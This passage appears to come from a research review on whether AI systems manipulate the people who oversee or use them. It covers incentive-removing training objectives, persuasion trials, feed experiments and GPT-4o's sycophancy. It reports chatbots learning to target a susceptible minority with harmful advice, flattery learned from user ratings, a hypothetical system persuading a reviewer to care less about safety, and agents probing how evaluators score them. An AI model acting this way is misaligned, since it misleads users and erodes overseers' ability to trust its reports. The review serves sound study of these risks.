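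All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers chose how the susceptible ones would react. They explain that repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would be expensive and could be unethical. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find a small exploitable group, if the group exists and the model can recognise its members. We still don't know from this study how many real people would reward harmful advice, whether a model could identify them from their messages, or whether they would still approve once the harm became clear.

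Chandna and colleagues, whose group includes one of the lead researchers on this study, accept that training on user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people. The best-known case is probably the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Some researchers now want models to learn much more about individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this but concedes, without testing the claim, that such models would gain powerful abilities to manipulate, since they could choose the argument most likely to work on each person.

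### Removing the incentive

If the reward is the main cause of manipulation, developers could leave a system's knowledge alone and change how it is rewarded for using that knowledge. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to write and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. Its examples include people's preferences and political beliefs.

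In a causal influence diagram of the transit case, one path runs from the system's proposal through the design of the station to the reviewer's mark. Another runs through her priorities, meaning how much she cares about safety, cost and so on. The system can therefore raise its mark by designing a better station or by persuading her to care less about evacuation. Her priorities are the delicate part, and Farquhar and colleagues want the system to get no reward for changing them.

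To achieve this, the developers score each proposal as if it had left her priorities alone. Ordinary training looks for the proposal *a* with the highest expected value of

*R*(*S*(*a*), *Z*(*a*))

where *S* is the station, *Z* is the reviewer's priorities, and *R* is the mark that follows from both. The path-specific objective is instead

*R*(*S*(*a*), *Z*(*a*₀))

where *a*₀ is some default, such as a neutral report. Imagine that a safe station with a neutral report would get 7 out of 10. A cheaper and less safe station would get 8 if its report first persuaded the reviewer that evacuation hardly matters, but only 5 under her original priorities. Ordinary training favours the second proposal because 8 is more than 7. The path-specific objective scores it at 5 and favours the safe station.

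The system can still have a full model of the reviewer's priorities and design a station to suit them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* illustrates the difference with a small example. A person is standing on a short path beside a river, and an agent can either take a longer path or push the person into the water and take the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with the path-specific objective gains nothing from moving the person, so it takes the longer path, but it can still respond to where the person is and will use the short path if no one is there.

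Applying this to a real reviewer is harder. Someone has to estimate what her priorities would have been if she had read the neutral report, which nobody can observe once she has read the other one. The developers therefore need a causal model of how reports affect reviewers. They could keep it out of the finished system, but they would still have to build the kind of human model that a restricted system is meant to avoid.

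They must also know which parts of the reviewer to protect. If they protect her priorities but forget her fatigue, the system can still gain by putting the evacuation times on page 400. They cannot simply protect her whole opinion of the station, because the mark would not measure whether the station is good. The objective also gives the system no credit for honest persuasion, even if the report contains sound new evidence that fires are more common than she thought and she rightly comes to care more about evacuation.

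Removing a system's incentive to influence people does not stop it from influencing them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method leads to safe results only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in exactly the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. But they know of no way to prove that a state is stable, and they note that a system might influence a delicate state systematically even without an incentive. Williams and colleagues doubt that this or any similar method is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

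A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would limit the influence itself. It compares how a person's preferences develop under a system with how they would have developed under a baseline, and caps both the total difference and the change at any one step. Unlike a path-specific objective, the cap would cover accidental as well as deliberate influence. But it also requires a baseline, and people from different cultures may disagree about which one is appropriate. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, the proposal would compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. Developers who applied the cap to each user would have to keep measuring that user, and so would collect the data needed to build a model of that user.

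### The experiments compared

The effects below are on different scales and come from very different tasks, so they do not show which kind of knowledge is most powerful.

| Study | Knowledge of people | Adaptation at run time | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Photographs and human category labels, but no data on responses | None | People chose the favoured picture 52% of the time at the smallest change (chance: 50%) |
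| Dezfouli and colleagues, key-press game | Model fitted to 770 people | None | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, choice game | Model fitted to 484 people | To each player's choices | Target chosen 70% of the time (baseline: 50%) |
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | A general idea that people like patterns | To each player's choices | Target chosen 69.8% of the time; about 65% for the best fixed schedule |
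| Wen and colleagues | Ratings, or a reward imitating how raters check programs | None | Approval up 6 to 14 points with little change in accuracy; cause disputed |
| Williams and colleagues | Feedback from simulated users and a description of each | To cues about the user | Harmful replies aimed at a susceptible 2% |

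## Trials comparing general and personalised persuasion

A persuader that knows people only in general has to send everyone the same message, while one with models of individuals can choose a message for each person. To measure what the individual models add, researchers have to compare tailored messages with the best single message, because comparing them with a weak one would exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

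Suppose 60% of the people who review the transit system's designs are type A and 40% are type B, and the system can send each reviewer one of four reports. In this invented example, each report raises a reviewer's support for a station by the following number of points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Report | Type A (60%) | Type B (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, which stresses cost | 10 | 0 | 6 |
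| 2, which stresses safety | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 3, which covers both | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, which covers neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system with no idea how reviewers respond might choose reports at random, which would gain 4.25 points on average. If it knows how reviewers respond in general, it can send everyone report 3 and gain 7. If it can also guess a reviewer's type correctly 80% of the time, it can send report 1 to the apparent As and report 2 to the apparent Bs, and gain 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it knows everyone's type for certain, it gains 10. The extra amount that comes from knowing individuals is

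individual gain = average result when the system chooses for each person − average result of the best single message

which is 3 points with certain knowledge and 1 point with the 80% guess.

This gain vanishes when one message is best for everyone, even if some people are much easier to persuade than others. If report 3 moved type A by 20 points and type B by 11, the system would do best to send it to everyone. The gain also vanishes when the system is bad at guessing types. If it always acts on its guess, it does no better than sending everyone report 3 once its accuracy falls to 70%. Below that, it could still gain slightly by sending report 3 whenever it guessed B, since B is the rarer type and those guesses are wrong more often. This smaller gain would disappear at an accuracy of about 61%.

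A trial comparing tailored reports (with the 80% guess) to randomly chosen ones would show a difference of 3.75 points. Researchers might attribute the whole difference to knowledge of individuals, although the system could have gained 2.75 of those points by sending everyone report 3. In political advertising research described by MIT News, Tappin and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing targeted advertisements with the one that worked best across the whole population. Targeting helped on some issues, but using several attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than using one.

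### A profile supplied in advance

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of persuasion by AI. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

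The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. They added the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it to the model's instructions. They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a reward model, a second model that used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade the participant. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

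Changes that required no profile increased persuasion much more than personalisation did. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Another method used a reward model without personal data, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This added 2.32 points for open-weight models but only 0.63 for commercial ones.

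This makes it a general model of how people respond to arguments. But it also took the conversation so far into account, so some of its benefit may have come from adapting to the person. The instruction to supply facts is a clearer case because it was the same for everyone, and it increased persuasion more than five times as much as personalisation did.

Some techniques that depend on understanding the listener, including moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the simplest instruction. Moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's moral values. In deep canvassing, the persuader invites people to talk about their own experiences.

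The 0.43 points are only what a short profile added when the model could also talk to the person, not the full effect of knowing about them. The models without a profile could still read what participants wrote, and models can form an internal estimate of a user from a conversation alone. A profile with more useful information might add more.

A small average effect can also reflect a large effect on a few people. Personalisation would add 0.43 points on average if it moved 2% of participants by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but in experiments with simulated users, a chatbot learned during training to single out a susceptible minority of about that size. To detect such an effect, a trial would have to identify these people in advance or have a great many participants.

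### Why other trials disagree

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested single messages of about 200 words. GPT-4 wrote some messages using up to nine true facts about the reader and others using false ones. For a third set of messages, it received no facts about the reader and wrote the best general message it could. The table gives the rise in support, in percentage points, compared with people who saw no persuasive message.

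| Issue | True facts | No facts | False facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On NATO, correct targeting beat false targeting by almost 5 points but lost to the general message by almost 3, so someone who saw only the comparison with false targeting would conclude that knowing the reader is very useful. On average, correct targeting was not clearly different from either false targeting or the general message, and giving GPT-4 more facts made no clear difference.

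In the invented example, learning a reviewer's type can never make a system do worse, since it can ignore the type and send report 3. GPT-4 did not have that option because the researchers told it to tailor its messages. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why tailoring didn't help. The strongest case for a policy may have nothing to do with the reader's age or religion. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. It may also have reduced a varied group to its most common opinion and written something that sounded like a stereotype.

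Other trials compare AI with human persuaders. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises one by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 received demographic facts about its opponent and was more persuasive than a human debater about two-thirds of the time. That figure combines the benefit of the facts with any general advantage GPT-4 had over the humans. *LLM-Generated Ads* reports such an advantage in advertising. People chose the AI's advertisement over the human's 59% of the time when both used general principles of persuasion, such as scarcity and appeals to authority, but only 51% of the time when both were tailored to a personality trait.

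Adding an untailored group can make an apparent benefit of personalisation disappear. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots used people's stated political preferences. Their later analysis found personalisation to be the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they included people who received unpersonalised replies, and personalisation's advantage was no longer significant. Costello and colleagues' experiment, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, had no untailored version of the persuasive conversation.

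The results also depend on what researchers measure. Matz and colleagues (2024) matched messages to people's psychological profiles in marketing, politics and health. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these messages had significantly more influence than untailored ones. The outcomes included how persuasive people thought a message was and how much they were willing to pay or donate. But two experiments on charity appeals show that people's ratings of a message can be a poor guide to what they do with their money.

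*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports experiments in which each participant saw six short posts from cancer charities. Some posts were general, some addressed the participant's own combination of age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some addressed a very different combination. Each participant had ten cents to keep or divide among the charities. In the second experiment, which had 642 participants, correctly personalised posts each received 13.7% of the money, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for posts aimed at the wrong group, a gain of about a quarter of a cent per post. Yet people rated the AI's personalised and general posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

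The first experiment, with 658 participants, found no significant gain in donations from personalisation over a general post, although it used the same AI-written posts as the second. The human-written posts differed. In the first experiment, people with academic training in behavioural science wrote them, while in the second, ordinary Americans wrote the personalised posts for people like themselves. The effect of a mistaken model of the reader was clearer. In both experiments, people found the AI's posts less persuasive when it had written them for the wrong sort of person than when it had written them for nobody in particular.

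### Which facts about a person help

Two 2026 trials both used GPT-5.4 and kept the arguments largely constant, but reached opposite results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. In half of the conversations, it connected each argument to the person's circumstances and values, such as their job, income, household and attitude to security.

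This kind of tailoring made people more likely to change their ranking (59.2% did, compared with 35.0% of the others) and moved them further towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's manner of speaking to the person's personality had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Neither kind of tailoring made people rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or likely to be right. The tailored arguments also made no clear difference to how likely people said they were to invest in the AI's favourite company, so the effect may be limited to close decisions like the order of three similar shares.

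Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people a problem closer to the transit case. A fictional city wanted to build a flood barrier, and experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. An AI argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone, but for half of the participants it explained them with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. When the AI's tone was neutral, these analogies reduced its effect on participants' confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. A warm tone with praise and emojis also reduced the effect when used without the analogies, but using both had about the same effect as using neither.

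The difference is probably because someone's income and plans are relevant to which shares they should buy, whereas an analogy with gardening is no reason to doubt a flood estimate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra material diluted the arguments, but they did not test this. Relevance would also help explain the small effects in politics, where a person's age or gender often has little to do with the case for a policy. In the transit example, knowing which budget the chief engineer has to defend would probably help a persuader more than knowing that she likes sailing.

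The untailored AI was still influential. Across the four versions of the flood trial, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither the analogies nor the tone detectably changed these decisions. A city that worried only about models of particular people would have overlooked most of this AI's influence.

### Adapting during a conversation

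A persuader without a profile can still learn from a person's replies. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with static 200-word messages, and conversation moved people 2.94 points (41%) further with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) further with GPT-4.5. Both gains are far larger than the benefit of a profile. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

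However, a nine-minute conversation can contain much more information than a 200-word message, and the researchers did not match the two for content. Across their different instructions to the models, each additional checkable claim was associated with a rise of about 0.30 points, so ten more claims would correspond to 3 points, about as much as conversation added. The comparison is rough because the models that made more claims may also have differed in other ways, but it means the advantage of conversation need not come from adapting to the person.

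In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues separated format from content more carefully. They had GPT-4 try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on either immigration or teachers' politics in the classroom. Each person received a general message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn debate, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked people about their own reasons for changing their minds. They then had another model summarise the central argument of each exchange in a sentence, and the summaries were largely alike across the four versions.

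All four versions moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly better than the general message. The trials were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have detected an advantage as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. This supports the explanation that conversation helps mainly by supplying more information. The interview fits that explanation less well, because the model offered no new information or arguments and worked only with what people told it, yet it was about as effective as the versions that did argue. This suggests that responding to a person can sometimes take the place of information.

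*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Ng, 2026), a smaller study, found some benefit from conversation even when the arguments were the same. Participants received arguments about sustainability as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text game. The chatbot did best on participants' own ratings and made the topic seem more important to them. But such ratings can mislead, since the game players reported learning less than the essay readers did but scored higher on a quiz a day later.

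None of these trials separates the effect of adapting to the person from the effect of having a conversation. Researchers could test this by running some conversations in which the language model receives a signal that the person has replied, but not the reply itself. If it persuaded people just as well, its success would not depend on learning about them. If it did much worse, the trials with profiles would have greatly understated the importance of the models of individuals that it builds during a conversation.

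Adaptation can also use signals that people do not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot about opinions they held. In some conversations, the headset secretly passed measurements of heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which had instructions to adapt its tone without mentioning them. People rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness in these conversations, compared with 2.33 without the measurements. Across all conversations, including those after the researchers revealed the sensing, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when sensing was on.

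The body signals may not have caused this. When Wei and colleagues switched off the measurements, they also removed the instructions to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, a style it could have adopted without any sensors. A fairer comparison would keep the instructions and give the chatbot another person's measurements. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because the study had only 24 participants and the confidence interval for the shift in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points.

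### Memory over several days

Most of these trials involve a single meeting, but an overseer may work with the same system for months. A five-day trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer to this. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third's received a profile that another model had written from a long questionnaire. The chatbots gave advice but were not trying to persuade people of a particular position, so the trial measured influence that personalisation might produce as a side effect.

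Personalisation mostly made no difference. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. Those with personalised chatbots did not feel closer to them than the others did, regret sharing information more, or accept more impossible suggestions in a final test. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated contact had more effect than personalisation. Removing the chatbot's memory would therefore not have prevented people from becoming attached to it.

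The exceptions mostly involve advice and disclosure. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in the final test, and the number of personal details they shared rose faster from day to day. More disclosure would give such a system more to remember, which could strengthen the effect over a longer period. But both results come from exploratory analyses with no correction for the number of tests, and participants did not report sharing more.

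After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one. The chatbots with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so information about the person cannot explain their result. The researchers suggest that the instructions to personalise, which were present from the start, may have caused it. Instructions could also have affected results in the other trials, because a personalised version usually differs from the ordinary one in its instructions as well as in the information it has about the person.

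Personalisation could also reduce dependence on AI. By the end of the trial, people with the memory-based or ordinary chatbot had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire had not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. This may be because a chatbot working from a file seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a friend.

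### From opinions to actions

A manipulator usually wants people to do something, such as approve a station, and changing their opinion may not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and e-mail addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

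The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first study (0.05) and weak and uncertain in the second (0.18). Instructing the AI to supply facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it increased signatures by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second study. The researchers warn that comparisons of personalised and general messages may be misleading if they measure only attitudes. The 0.43 points from the 2025 trials are therefore weak evidence of how much a profile would help someone trying to get a signature.

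The most successful strategy, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques as the conversation went on. Its advantage may come from adapting to the person or from having more techniques available, and it beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points. The researchers conclude that getting people to talk to the AI at all may matter more than the choice of technique.

The effect on signing occurred mostly among people who already supported the cause. An individual model could therefore help choose whom to approach, even if everyone receives the same message. If a campaign has time for 1,000 conversations, it will collect more extra signatures by finding sympathetic people than by talking to people at random. Trials that assign people to messages at random do not measure this advantage, because the persuader cannot choose whom it talks to. A transit system that could send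 its design to any of ten reviewers would have the same opportunity.

### What the general messages already contain

The "general" message in these trials comes from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, including a great deal about persuasion, and not from a system limited to a task vocabulary. In the invented example, such a model could already choose report 3. The trials measure how much information about individuals adds to those 7 points, but not what raised the score from 4.25 to 7. A system with only a list of seat widths and waiting times might not reach 4.25, because someone else had to write the four reports.

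Comparisons of models of different sizes come closest to testing the effect of general knowledge about people. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-weight models the same conversational training, those built with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive. But larger models are also more fluent and better at reasoning, so this increase doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about people. Even the smallest model had learned from 2.4 trillion words and word fragments, far more than any task language contains.

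The trials show that a ban on models of particular people would leave a language model with most of its measured power to change opinions. They do not show whether a vocabulary of general human concepts is dangerous by itself. A persuader trained only on technical material would be a better test of what the vocabulary contributes, but none of the trials included one.

### Persuasion that is not manipulation

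The most effective persuader is not necessarily the most manipulative, because a good argument can also shift people's agreement ratings. In the 2025 trials, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, and people who change their minds after hearing relevant facts may be reasoning well.

However, the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But false claims do not seem to explain why it was persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and across all the trials, inaccurate claims gave no advantage after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that gives people more claims than they can check may still be exploiting a weakness, even if most of the claims are true.

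Researchers can look for covert influence by telling people about it and measuring how much of the effect remains. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when it disclosed its intention to persuade them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political advertisements tailored to the reader's personality. Neither result shows how much of the influence was manipulation. Disclosure may make people distrust a persuader's good arguments too, and people who know that an advertisement is tailored to them may still be unable to tell how it affects them.

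The trial with the drug companies shows how tailored reasons can mislead without any false statement. The AI presented its ranking as its own judgement, but the ranking came from a rota of all six possible orders. It would have connected the same person's job and savings to whichever order it received. The personal arguments sounded like advice about which shares suited the participant, although suitability had played no part in the ranking. Participants noticed the tailoring and reported that the AI had influenced them, but they learned about the rota only at the end.

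## What deployed systems show

In the persuasion trials, researchers chose the AI's goal and ended each trial after minutes or days. Companies run deployed systems for years, with whatever incentives the business creates. Some of these systems have almost no information about people, while others can read a user's e-mail.

### Proteins and Go

Among widely used systems, AlphaFold comes closest to a restricted one. It receives a protein's amino acid sequence as a string of letters and returns the positions of the protein's atoms. DeepMind trained it mostly on structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory. That data slightly reflects human interests, because scientists are more likely to study proteins that matter to medicine, but it contains no information about how a reader responds to a claim. Biologists have relied on AlphaFold for years without any known case of it manipulating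 them.

AlphaFold can influence people, since biologists decide which experiments to run partly based on its predictions. Each prediction comes with a confidence score, which could mislead a busy reader just as a confident safety summary could. But DeepMind trained the score to match how close the prediction came to the laboratory structure. Inflated confidence would have lowered the reward, which did not depend on biologists' approval.

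In 2017, DeepMind gave its Go program AlphaGo Zero the rules and had it learn by playing against itself. A trick that works only on a tired amateur loses against a copy of the program, so training discourages it. People play against programs trained this way, and professionals study their moves, but the programs gained nothing in training from human lapses.

A clean record is weak evidence when misbehavior wouldn't help a system do its task. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a technical vocabulary gives a system a dangerous understanding of people. If it does, manipulation still wouldn't have helped AlphaFold predict protein structures, so you would expect a clean record perhaps 99 times in 100. If it doesn't, you would expect one every time. The record barely moves the odds of danger, from 1:1 to 99:100. AlphaFold is also a poor test of words like "seat", because the concepts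 of amino acids and atomic positions depend so little on human needs.

A system given a technical task may still pay attention to whoever scores it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into agents that tried to learn how a technical evaluation was scoring them, even though their task was not about people. The agents were language models with broad training, so the case provides little evidence about AlphaFold. But if a person does the scoring, an agent that tries to learn how the scoring works is trying to learn about that person.

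### Flattery learned from pooled ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

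OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A combined score can favor flattery even if nobody rewards it on purpose. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8.

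The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users in aggregate, so the model learned from them that people in general tend to like agreement. OpenAI wrote in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit them all. The problem was in that default, so even a user with no history could have encountered it.

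Memory of individuals seems to have played a smaller part. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory could still have played a larger part, because the same update changed how the model used it, and OpenAI called its assessment early.

The model did need some information about each person, though, because it couldn't validate someone's doubts without reading them. It got this information from the conversation, so erasing everyone's stored memories would have left the flattery largely intact. To prevent the flattery, a ban on models of particular people would have to stop a chatbot from responding to what people tell it.

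OpenAI's checks before the release mostly missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial could hardly have revealed the fault, since it measured roughly what the new reward had measured, which is the worry Kumar and Garrabrant raise about audits.

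It is less clear whether the episode counts as manipulation. The flattery exploited people's liking for praise, but it was obvious enough that many users complained. A subtler version might have stayed in use longer.

### Feeds with and without personalisation

Social media companies were predicting what individual users would click on long before chatbots had memories. Researchers can test how much these predictions matter by replacing a personalised feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first.

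*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual feed with a chronological one on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. The participants were consenting American adults who had answered invitations at the top of their feeds. Those who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group with the usual feed. The chronological feed also contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but participants' political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did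 not change significantly.

Models of individual users may affect what people think as well as how long they stay. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For users who were already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not change their views.

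This is probably because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts. Those who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. An experiment that only switches personalisation off can therefore miss influence the algorithm has already had. The two groups may also have differed to begin with, since people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it.

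The political shift on X may depend less on models of individual users than it first appears. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. A system that only showed people more of what they already believed would not have raised that share for Democrats. Posts from activists followed the user's own politics more closely, though, so the feed combined a shift common to everyone with some personalization.

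There are other reasons to be cautious about the lack of attitude change on Facebook. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists several, including that three months may be too short and that participants still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that ranking may change what people write, which an experiment on a few readers cannot detect. When its researchers asked about individual posts, users reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by engagement-based ranking than after reading chronological ones.

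In experiments on short-video apps, personalisation increased use. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese TikTok, to switch off personalisation for four weeks. These users spent less time on Douyin afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently, but their opinions did not become more or less polarised. People paid to stop using the app altogether went back to using it about as much as before. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week with a less personalised feed. They opened the app less often and for less time, and felt more in control but enjoyed it less. Everyone in that study had the personalised week first, so some of the decline could have another cause.

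In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. For some users, it replaced each advertisement with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. This changed how well the advertisements matched the user but not how many appeared. Clicks fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, and time spent actively using Facebook fell by 13% over nineteen weeks. For other users, the extension hid most advertisements, which increased active time by only 6% over the first six weeks. How well advertisements suit people may therefore matter more to them than how many they see.

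| Experiment | Change and duration | Effect on use | Effect on attitudes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, three months | About a fifth less time | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off on X, seven weeks | Higher when switched on | More conservative when switched on; no change when switched off |
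| *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | Personalisation off on Douyin, four weeks | Lower afterwards | No change in polarisation; worse opinion of Douyin |
| *For you vs. for everyone* | Less personalised TikTok feed, one week | Fewer and shorter visits | More sense of control, less enjoyment |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Other people's advertisements on Facebook, up to nineteen weeks | 13% less active time in the long run | No change in the payment people wanted for giving up Facebook |

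None of these experiments measures the gain from tailoring to individuals, which the persuasion trials tried to measure. That would require a comparison with the best single feed for everybody, and a chronological feed is not the best. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. A company could fill a feed with popular posts by counting likes, without a model of any particular user, and some of the extra engagement may come from that. Experiments that swap advertisements between users have the same weakness, because an advertisement chosen for a stranger is a weaker comparison than the one that most people click on.

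A ranking rule that ignores the reader can also affect attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. A language model found posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved these up or down in users' feeds. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by two points out of 100, and the effect did not detectably differ between the parties. The rule did not depend on who was reading, although X had already chosen the posts for each user. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which recruited 9,386 users for a test of five alternative rankings, reports lower polarisation without a loss of engagement.

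More time on an app isn't proof of manipulation, and neither is a click on a well-matched advertisement, since the person may want the product. The TikTok users' mixed feelings suggest that personalisation gave them something they enjoyed and also weakened their control over how much they used it. Usage figures alone cannot separate these two effects.

### Memory and agreement

A chatbot with a memory could use what it knows about someone to tell them what they want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from an internet forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if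 it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong.

The models' rates ranged from 30% to 73% when they had no information about the user. When they received a short profile drawn from a student's conversations, the rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It did not change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

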